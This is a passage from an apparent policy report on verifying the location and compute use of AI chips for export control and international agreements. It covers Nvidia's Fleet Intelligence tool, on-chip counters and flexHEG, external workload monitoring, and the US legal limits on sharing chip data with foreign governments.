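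The operator and Nvidia both hold the data. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. Customers who rent the GPUs can see some of the error data. The operator can download an inventory report, signed by Nvidia, for outsiders such as auditors.

Nvidia's *Reports* says that signature proves that Nvidia's service produced this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the locations are right or that the operator registered every machine. Nvidia doesn't enter the signatures in a public log, so it could sign one inventory for BIS and a different one for Chinese officials, and neither would find out unless they compared files. Publicly logging a hash of each report, as manufacturers could do for firmware releases, would show that a second version existed without revealing the contents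 of either.

An agreement that lasted many years would also need a different way of handling old reports. If Nvidia replaces its signing key, it offers only the new public key and tells customers to download their reports again with a new signature. A foreign government could check an old copy only if it had kept the old key.

### A product ahead of the rules

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

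Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether BIS will get data outside its audits.

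Fleet Intelligence could easily become the standard for Nvidia's chips before Commerce writes any rules. Even if the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, draft rules would not be due until about September 2027. By then, many foreign cloud companies may have been using the tool for months. The June text would also help the tool by restricting the first round to existing techniques.

Buyers have their own reasons to adopt the tool. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Martin quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia as saying they would gladly promise to implement the tool if that helped customers get approval. A company in that position has little reason to wait for a more open alternative.

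The tool can't be the whole standard, however, because it doesn't cover chips from AMD or Google, and its attestation doesn't work on Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Commerce would need another method for all of these chips, including Hopper's H200, which President Trump said in December 2025 he would let Nvidia sell to China.

For Commerce, approving a set of functions would be safer than approving a named product. It could publish what any tool must prove, run the same tests on each one, and let Fleet Intelligence qualify for a limited period. If Commerce simply accepted Nvidia's signed reports, its audit procedures would soon depend on their format and on Nvidia's servers. Reversing that dependence would take months rather than years, because most of the changes would be to software. The agent already has a setting for the address of the server it reports to, so a version that also reported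 to a second verifier might need little new code. But every operator would have to install it, and Nvidia would have little commercial reason to help.

### The H20 dispute

China questioned Nvidia about chip tracking before the company had released a tracking tool. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that somebody could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export limits. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the Trump administration had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks before the summons.

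The regulator's public reasons came largely from the American debate. Its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials".

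Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argues that such features should not exist. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes its central claim: "There is no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor".

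Reber was right about the engineering, since hackers could exploit a hidden way into a chip. But his argument also counts against closed firmware, because a customer who can't examine it can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. He was also not an ideal person to persuade Beijing, since he is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

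Nvidia's later assurances had a similar weakness. In December 2025 it wrote that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology and that Fleet Intelligence was optional. Less than a year later, it announced that some foreign customers would have to use the tool. The claim about hardware may still be true, because the Fleet Intelligence agent is software on the host computer. But that distinction doesn't help a Chinese regulator who wants to know whether an American company can locate Chinese data centres.

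China may have had other motives, such as steering buyers towards Chinese chips or gaining leverage in trade talks. If the accusation was purely tactical, publishing code would not have ended it. Openness would still have made the accusation harder to sustain with other governments, whose engineers could have checked it themselves. The dispute also shows that a proposed mandate can raise suspicion before anyone has built the mechanism, so a company that waits for an accusation before preparing its evidence will probably be too late.

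### How open is open enough

Which "proof materials" a rival would accept depends on how much the rival can examine. The times in this table are rough judgements for a design that starts out closed.

| Degree of openness | What a rival can establish | What it still has to trust | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The manufacturer vouches for the chip's answers | Almost everything | None |
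| Inspection under confidentiality | Its experts found no backdoor in the material they saw | That the material was complete and matches the product | Months, mostly for legal agreements |
| Published protocol | Its own verifier can read and check the answers | Whatever happens in the chip before it signs | Weeks |
| Published source code | Experts anywhere can look for flaws, and can rebuild the firmware if the build is reproducible | The hardware and the code fixed in it | Months, if the company owns all the code |
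| Published hardware design, with sampling of finished chips | The sampled circuits match a design that anyone can study | The other chips, and changes too subtle for the laboratory to see | A new chip generation, unless the security circuits are already separate |

Confidential inspection appeals to companies because competitors don't see their code. Britain tried it with the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's telecoms equipment for the British government. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors couldn't confirm that the source code they had read matched what the equipment ran. Britain was also the customer and could threaten to stop buying. Chinese inspectors would have less leverage over Nvidia, and other countries would have to take the inspectors' word for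 the result.

A first mandate should at least require a published protocol. Publishing the security firmware's source code would add much more. It would also expose less of Nvidia's commercial knowledge than publishing the code that makes its GPUs fast, if the two sets of code are separate.

### From a published design to a finished chip

Even a fully published design doesn't prove what the factory made. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code. Software turns that code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout of shapes. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the chip, layer by layer. Someone could add or change a circuit at any of these stages without touching the published files.

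A verifier can check firmware by comparing fingerprints, but this doesn't work for silicon, because an altered chip could return the fingerprint of the published design. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because a hidden circuit could become active only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

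The alternative is to take finished chips apart. A laboratory removes one layer at a time, destroying the chip, and photographs each layer with an electron microscope to compare it with the published layout. This would be an enormous job for a whole H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, but is much more manageable for a small, separate security block. The laboratory would still have to examine the connections around the block, because a wire that bypassed it could defeat it even if the block matched the published design perfectly. Some changes are very hard to see, such as altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing their shape.

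Because examination destroys the chips, inspectors can check only a sample. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The required sample size depends heavily on how many altered chips it would take to do harm. The costs below assume a price of roughly $50,000 a chip, as implied by IAPS's inspection estimate, and exclude laboratory work.

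| Altered chips among 1,000,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Cost of the destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59 | $3 million |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | $150 million |
| 100 | About 30,000 | $1.5 billion |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that wants to hide a large training run, which would have to alter tens of thousands of chips, but badly against a manufacturer that puts a spying circuit into 100 chips bound for one military site. The figures also hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognised only half, the sample of 59 would have to grow to 119.

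How inspectors choose the chips matters as much as how many they choose. A manufacturer that supplies the samples can pick good ones, so inspectors should take chips at random from working racks, have each one sign a challenge, and keep it under seal until it reaches the laboratory. Each state would want its own laboratory and therefore its own sample, since two laboratories can't take the same chip apart.

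### A public mechanism and private case files

A mandate could require companies to publish everything that determines a chip's answer and whether it passes: the protocol, the security firmware, the design of the security circuits, the location calculation and the time limits. BIS would keep its investigative information secret, including tips from informants, suspicions about shell companies, the sites it plans to visit next and the positions of any hidden trackers.

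A smuggler gains little from the published half. He can read the time limit for his chips, but he still can't meet it from the wrong country. He can unplug the chips and claim they broke, but he could have thought of that anyway, and he doesn't know which broken chips BIS will ask to see.

A rival has more reason to worry about the secret half. If secret information could change a chip's result from pass to fail, Chinese officials couldn't reproduce that result, and publishing the rest would achieve little. BIS should therefore be able to use secret information to decide whom to investigate, but never to determine what a chip reports or whether it passes. Under an agreement, each state could keep its own intelligence sources on the same terms and use them to choose where to request an inspection, without having to explain why.

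The split is hardest to maintain when BIS discovers that smugglers are exploiting a flaw in the mechanism. Investigators may want to leave the flaw in place while they trace the chips, but a rival may suspect that Washington is saving it for its own use. A fixed deadline for telling the manufacturer and the other verifiers, such as 90 days, would give investigators some time without keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

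With Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, Nvidia publishes the agent, which matters most to its customers, but keeps secret the parts that would matter most to a rival. It could publish the location calculation and the positions of its servers within weeks. The firmware would take longer, especially if it includes code that belongs to other companies.

Secrecy is easier to reverse than publication, but a later release can't show what earlier firmware did unless outsiders kept copies or fingerprints of it. If the security circuits are also integrated with the rest of the GPU, Nvidia can't publish them without revealing its most valuable designs, and would probably refuse. Commerce can leave the publication date open in a first mandate, but designers need to know early to keep the security circuits separate.

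## Leaving room for location checks to grow into compute accounting

Security circuits that designers keep separate from the rest of a GPU could prove its location and later support compute accounting. If they could also read the chip's clock, activity counters and network links, they could sign statements about how long the chip ran, how much arithmetic it did and which other chips it worked with. An agreement that limits AI training would need most of this information, though BIS doesn't need any of it to catch smugglers.

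### From a chip's place to its work

Each step in the evidence depends on the earlier ones. For instance, a record of working hours proves little if half the chips at a site are missing from the register.

| What the verifier learns | New evidence it needs | A treaty rule it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | A signed, timed reply | Registered chips stay at declared sites |
| How many chips a site holds | A complete register, with inspections or a count of tags | No site holds more than 10,000 chips |
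| How long they ran | A protected clock and a record of activity | Chips stay idle during an agreed pause |
| How many operations they did | Protected counters of arithmetic | A state keeps within a yearly computing budget |
| Which chips worked together | The identity of each chip's partners and the data exchanged | No training run exceeds a set number of operations |
| What kind of work it was | Signals that distinguish training from other work, or code and data that an inspector can re-run | Companies may run finished models but not train large new ones |

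Treaty designers ask for the lower steps most often. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports of compute use, but only four include on-chip checks of activity and three include re-running declared work. A mandate limited to location checks would still produce data for such a register, but it could not verify a limit on training.

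### What 10,000 chips could have done

Suppose a site holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and location checks confirm that they all stayed there for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The most they could have done is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so real workloads use only part of their peak capacity. At 40% utilization, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵.

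Whether this ceiling is useful depends on the limit a treaty sets. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes. A US order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). If a treaty limited each run to 10²⁶, location and count alone would be enough to clear this site for the 90 days, because even at full speed the chips would need 116 days to reach the limit. If the limit were 10²⁵, the chips could finish a forbidden run in 29 days at 40% utilization, and the location checks would show nothing unusual.

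The figure of 10¹⁵ also depends on how precisely the chip represents each number. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit integers. At that rate the site's ceiling rises to 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is no longer safely below the higher limit. A treaty would have to specify which number formats count, or the verifier would have to assume the fastest one.

The ceiling also doesn't show whether the work was one training run. The 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could be a single large run, 31 runs of 10²⁴, three months of answering customers' questions, or one site's share of a larger run spread over several data centres. Records of working time would tighten the ceiling, since chips active for only 45 days could have done only half as much. Counters would replace the estimate with a measurement, but neither they nor the records would distinguish one run from 31.

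One answer is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a data centre keeping a register of its chips' activities and letting a verifier check parts of it. The site in the example has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million of them at 40% utilization, or 2.8 million at full speed. A cautious verifier would assume full speed and ask the site to account for at least 87% of its chip-hours.

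However, unexplained hours add up across sites. Ten sites with 2 million unexplained hours each would all pass that test, but together they would have enough for two forbidden runs at 40% utilization. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training over many data centres for this reason, and think verifiers may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

### Counters, logs and links

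The H100 already has some of the instruments needed for compute accounting. According to Ansari, it counts floating-point operations (its basic arithmetic steps), instructions, memory accesses and the traffic on its links. But engineers designed these counters for debugging. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings. The H100 also has no sealed log to store them.

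A protected counter is one that the owner's software can read but not change. The chip's security processor would read it directly and sign the value. If firmware already controls access to the counter, a firmware update might be enough to protect it. If the host can write to the circuit without going through the firmware, protecting the counter would require new silicon.

The readings then have to stay intact until someone checks them. A security processor could log the counters, the time and a hash of the previous entry every hour. Deleting one entry would break the chain of hashes. But the owner could restore a month-old copy of the whole log, which would erase every entry since then and still leave a consistent chain.

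To catch an owner who restores an old copy of the log, the chip needs a small piece of storage for a counter that can only go up and that survives a loss of power. After 90 days of hourly log entries, the counter would read 2,160. If the owner restored the log from day 60, which has 1,440 entries, the verifier would see that 720 were missing. The fuses that chips use to count firmware versions wouldn't work for this, because a counter with 64 steps would run out in less than three days.

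Metering the links between chips is harder. A traffic total shows how much data a chip sent but not which chip received it, which is what a treaty verifier mainly wants to know. But if a chip encrypts its output so that only named partners can read it, a list of the keys it used is also a list of the chips it could have worked with. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links to its neighbours would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its slower connection to the rest of the data centre would use about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might reduce both figures.

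| Provision | What chips have now | What firmware might add | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity counters | Counters on the H100 that a host can tamper with | Signed readings, if the security processor can reach the counters | Counters that the host cannot reset or bypass |
| Signed logs | Signed reports on firmware, but no sealed log of activity | Linked entries | Permanent memory for months of entries |
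| Storage that nobody can rewind | Fuses with a few dozen steps | Very little | A number that can rise thousands of times |
| Metering of links | Traffic totals | Signed totals | Fast encryption that identifies each partner, on the chip or in its network controller |
| Spare capacity in the security processor | Several small processors on Nvidia's GPUs | New tasks for any that are idle | A processor strong enough to recheck some of the chip's arithmetic |

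The storage is probably the best feature to ask designers for early, because it takes up very little space, no update can add it later, and every log depends on it.

Ansari describes a different kind of meter, made up of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the block stops the circuit it guards until it receives a new licence. The redundancy makes this design hard to defeat, but the design also acts as a kill switch, which is unnecessary for an agreement that only requires measurements.

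### How flexHEG would measure a training run

The flexHEG design combines these provisions in one system with two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small, open-source computer that observes the AI chip's work, tests it against a rule and signs the result. It does this inside the device, so the developer's code and data do not have to leave the device. The secure enclosure is a sealed container around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

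A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which Petrie and Aarne consider enough against a state that wants to cheat in secret. A stronger, tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine conductive mesh running through its wall. Drilling into the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance, and battery-powered sensors detect the change and erase the chip's keys.

In a stricter version, the sensors also destroy the chip, for example by sending a surge of stored charge through it. This is necessary only for enforcing promises about future behavior, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

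The third element, the Interlock, determines what the guarantee processor can observe. It sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip, so the guarantee processor does not have to rely on the chip to report its own communications. For the same reason, designers can add it to a chip without knowing the chip's inner workings. It could be part of the chip, its memory, or a replacement network controller.

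With an Interlock on every chip, Petrie and Aarne can count the operations behind a particular model:

1. The operator switches the chips off and on to clear their memory. Each Interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The Interlock adds up the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another, the Interlock attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
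4. The receiving Interlock merges this list with its own. If a session is on both, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the Interlock signs the final list.

Keeping a separate count for each session prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list of separate counts shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

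This would show whether the site's 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations were one run or many, which location and count could not. If they were 31 separate runs of equal size, no list would total more than about 10²⁴.

A developer could still try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the partly trained model, and later feeding that model back in as ordinary input to a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect large inputs, or that the Interlock accept them only after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a developer using 10²⁷ operations in stages would spend more than two years waiting. Small inputs could enter without inspection or delay as long as the log recorded their size.

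*From operations to workloads.* To learn what kind of work the chips did, the guarantee processor would need a record of each mathematical step and each transfer of data, which it could check by repeating a random sample of the steps. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add 10 kilobytes to the record every second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, so the devices would have to summarise the record as they went. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most valuable advance in checking workloads, but say it needs significant research.

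Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check. The technical report is frank about several problems:

- States can probably break into the best enclosures now on sale, and nobody outside government knows what it would cost them per chip.
- Cooling has to pass through the enclosure. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.
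- An Interlock close to the chip sees more but has to be much faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, compared with 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network.
- The count can miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

Petrie and Aarne wanted a flexHEG system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that now looks out of reach, since Ansari still listed flexHEG in April 2026 among the mechanisms that require research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full development project would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is tiny compared with what companies spend on the chips, so money is not the main obstacle. But Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, doubt that companies will build it unprompted, because none has the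 right mix of skills and incentives.

### Watching the chips from outside

On-chip measurement may be unnecessary if inspectors can measure the chips from outside. Researchers made more visible progress on outside measurement in 2026 than on flexHEG.

One method uses the difference in how training and inference (running a finished model) draw electricity. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's weights, which mostly involves moving data instead of calculating, so its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the signal in five-second stretches while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

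They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between stretches of inference, and the classifier caught this 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so a state that used them would need more chips or more time.

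Rahman and Tajdari used nine built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, instead of a probe. They read these once a second on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only about 43% on the disguise that was hardest to detect. The measurements are free to collect and reveal no code or data. But an owner who controls the software can replay old readings while the chip does something else, so the method works against a state only if the chip protects its readings. The counters and logs described above would therefore make this method usable against a state.

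*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learns what the owner's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't need to recognise training. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip but too high for a data centre. If it held across 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, which is reasonable because a large training run would set off thousands of alarms at once.

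The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all hidden training that ran alongside inference on the same chip. It still caught ordinary training and gave no sign of a fault, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the chip ran while they made the recordings.

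Monfared and colleagues propose a check that needs neither instruments nor trustworthy firmware. The verifier sends the chip a demanding calculation and times how long it takes to return the result. A chip that its owner has declared idle should run the calculation at full speed, so a slow result suggests it is busy with something else. The researchers present these timings as rough indicators, not proof. The test calculations also use a good deal of power.

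#### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Network monitoring works on a whole data centre at once. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The data centre keeps the original data.
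2. It rewrites the technical fields and the timing of each packet, in which somebody could hide a message.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The data centre supplies the matching data to a secure facility, where neither the verifier's staff nor anyone else can read it.
4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

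The design is meant to stop the results of a hidden run from leaving over the network, but it does not directly detect the run, a large gap that its designers acknowledge. A state could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building. It could also carry the model out on a disk, so guards and cameras would have to cover the building's exits. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the network between the chips, which would observe training more directly.

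Inspectors can repeat training as well as inference. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and gives the verifier their hashes. The verifier picks two consecutive snapshots, and a trusted computer repeats the steps between them to check that the first leads to the second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* counts this among the low-overhead methods, but says it gives statistical confidence instead of cryptographic proof. Both states would have to trust the computer that repeats the work, and small differences between machines can change the result.

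A cruder option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that users exchange with a model, but not the updates that chips share during training. Engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. The method is becoming less useful, however. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

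| Check | What it can establish | What it requires | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected on-chip counters | Working time, operations and probably the kind of work | Trust in the chip's hardware and firmware | Unprotected counters exist |
| FlexHEG with an Interlock | Operations behind each model | An enclosure that withstands a state | Requires research and development |
| Power probe | Training or other work, chip by chip | Inspectors' equipment beside every monitored chip | Tested on single chips |
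| Network monitoring with re-running | Whether declared work explains the traffic | Guarded buildings and a trusted facility | Published specification |
| Limits on connections | That large joint runs would be slow | Inspectors who can check the wiring | Needs minor changes to equipment |

The outside checks work on chips from any manufacturer, including old ones, and engineers can improve them without waiting for new chips. They could well make most on-chip measurement unnecessary for a few hundred large data centres that admit inspectors. They are much less suited to thousands of small sites, or to a state that refuses to let foreign equipment into its buildings.

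They aren't automatically better for privacy either. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical signals to reconstruct the design and weights of AI models. A rival's probe would therefore have to send its readings to a sealed device that reported only the result of the check, and both sides would need to inspect that device.

Capacity on the chip is insurance in case outside checks fail, since it costs little to include and can't be added quickly later.

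### Why room for growth could backfire

Leaving room for compute accounting may create political problems. Suppose a data-centre owner in Malaysia is told that a new law requires only proof of location, but the law also requires chips to have protected operation counters, months of sealed logs and a security processor with spare capacity. The owner could reasonably conclude that more monitoring will follow. The CAIS Action Fund's assurance that the required software would not expose anyone's models or computations is less convincing if an update could make it untrue.

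Rivals would object more strongly to a mandate that required the parts of a workload monitor, and after the H20 dispute, China's internet regulator would be unlikely to ignore one. If foreign buyers then turned to Chinese chips, the mandate would collect less location data, for the sake of functions that no treaty yet requires. On this view, Commerce should require only location checks.

The objection has merit, but it applies to some parts more than others. A counter that only goes up reveals nothing about anyone's work. Sealed logs are more sensitive, though much less so if they stay on the chip until the owner chooses to release them. An Interlock that can read all of a chip's traffic deserves most of the suspicion, and a first mandate doesn't need one. Kill switches and expiring licences would make every other part look more threatening, so designers should keep them out of the same package.

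Some buyers might want the measurements, and a feature with commercial uses is easier to defend than one whose only purpose is to support a future agreement. Ammann and Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer, when sellers knew how far a car had travelled and buyers had to guess. A sealed count of working hours would similarly show the buyer of a second-hand GPU how much it had been used. It could also help a cloud customer confirm that it received the computing time it paid for.

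Hiding the spare capacity would only delay the argument until somebody took a chip apart. It would be better to separate the two requests. Commerce could write a binding rule that requires only location checks and bars anyone from using them to collect activity data without a new law or the owner's consent. The industry could publish a voluntary standard for counters and storage, which Chinese designers could also adopt. Chip companies may ignore a voluntary standard, however, and Commerce would then have to decide whether at least the storage was important enough to require despite objections.

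## Whether the law lets chip data be shared with foreign governments

Counters and sealed logs are of little use to an agreement if the government that collects the readings can't show them to the other side. Under Huizenga's June text, whether the US can share them depends first on section 1761(h), the confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is the main US statute on exports of commercial technology. The June text applies this clause to chip data in the same way as to other export records.

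The clause restricts publication, and the Secretary of Commerce can probably lift it for another government without asking Congress. Some other barriers are harder to remove, and several are outside the United States.

### What section 1761(h) protects

The confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls covers almost everything BIS receives: licence applications, company reports, required company records, and evidence from investigations. It would cover a chip's identity, site, owner and latest check. BIS must withhold this information from "public disclosure", even in response to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

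The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can ask for any record, but the committee can't disclose confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Export Control Transparency Act also requires Commerce to report some licence requests to Congress, with the names of the applicant and end user, according to the law firm Troutman.

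The clause has no rule on sharing chip data with foreign governments. Its sharing provisions cover only federal agencies, Congress and Congress's audit office, so it can be read in two ways.

On the first reading, the clause bars only publication, so BIS may share records with another government in confidence. Justice Department lawyers interpreted an earlier version in much the same way in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981). They concluded that Commerce could give export records to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies because Congress had prohibited only disclosure to the public. Congress used the same phrase, "withheld from public disclosure", in 2018.

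A cautious government lawyer could object that the 1981 opinion dealt only with federal agencies, which another statute separately allowed to share information. There is no such general permission for sharing with Beijing. The opinion also quotes members of Congress who wanted to keep information about exporters' customers and prices from foreign competitors, and a foreign government could pass the data to its own companies. Congress may have meant its list of approved recipients to exclude everyone else.

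The first reading fits the words better. The list of protected records includes information "obtained or furnished" in connection with a treaty or other international agreement, which suggests that Congress expected governments to share some of it. But "furnished" might refer only to what companies give BIS. An official would want clearer permission, since disclosing the data without authorization could be a crime under the trade secrets law.

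### What the national-interest exception permits

The exception could provide that permission. According to the 1981 opinion, the Secretary can make a single determination for a whole class of information, and the president can order the Secretary to make it. President Carter had done so to give law-enforcement and intelligence agencies routine access. The Justice Department also reasoned that the power to release information to everyone includes the lesser power to release it to a federal agency. The same reasoning would apply to a foreign government that promised to keep the data confidential, although the Department did not have to decide that.

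The statute sets no test for the national interest and gives companies no right to notice or a hearing. The June text also applies section 1762 of the same act, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. A company would therefore find it hard to stop a release in court.

A willing administration could allow sharing under the exception within days, but its successor could reverse the decision just as quickly, so Chinese officials might lose access to the data partway through an agreement. The exception would therefore be adequate for a trial exchange but a poor basis for ten years of verification.

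### Other American limits

*Trade secrets.* A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or confidential statistics without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The 1981 opinion treats a general authorization as enough legal authority and concludes that a national-interest determination would provide one, at least for sharing between agencies. If the same holds for foreign governments, a single determination would remove both barriers.

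*Export filings.* Companies also file details of each shipment in a separate system with its own confidentiality law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* forbids them to give these filings to foreign governments for any purpose. The Census Bureau (2022) reminded exporters of this after a rise in requests from foreign governments. The Secretary can release the filings in the national interest, with safeguards, but that would require a second determination under this separate law. Commerce could avoid this by collecting the same facts from companies under the chip mandate instead of copying them from the filings into its register.

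Evidence from investigations is protected from publication like other export records, and agencies must also protect their sources and methods when they share it with each other. If prosecutors obtained a record through a grand jury, a judge might have to approve its release. BIS would have fewer problems if it kept the register separate from its case files, so that an entry didn't reveal whether anyone was under investigation.

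The Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2015) already allows BIS to give records about individuals to foreign governments for law enforcement or to meet treaty obligations. For treaties, BIS may disclose only what is necessary and relevant. Few chip records would contain more personal information than a site manager's name. Under the notice, BIS usually keeps records for 5 to 15 years, which is a long time to keep a detailed history of other countries' data centres.

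A 2009 executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive. A map of every chip that military contractors use might qualify, even though the address of one chip is hardly secret. The president can declassify such a map, and agencies have procedures for showing classified material to foreign governments without declassifying it.

*The arms embargo* wouldn't by itself stop BIS from telling China where a commercial chip is, though it would make the decision harder to defend in Congress. The embargo restricts weapons, military services and related technical data, while Nvidia's GPUs fall under Commerce's controls on commercial goods. The June text uses the list of embargoed countries only to define a destination of concern.

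Sharing technical data about the mechanism is a more serious problem. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section requires the president to prohibit unauthorized transfers of technology to foreign persons, particularly where a country may threaten national security. Export law counts foreign governments as foreign persons. Nvidia would probably need a licence to let Chinese experts examine its unpublished firmware or circuit designs, even in a locked room in California.

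BIS could grant an export license, but publishing the design would usually make one unnecessary. Export rules generally don't control technology that is already public, though some special rules apply to encryption software. A manufacturer that chose confidential inspection instead would need the US government's permission for each rival it wanted to reassure.

### Law in the buyer's country

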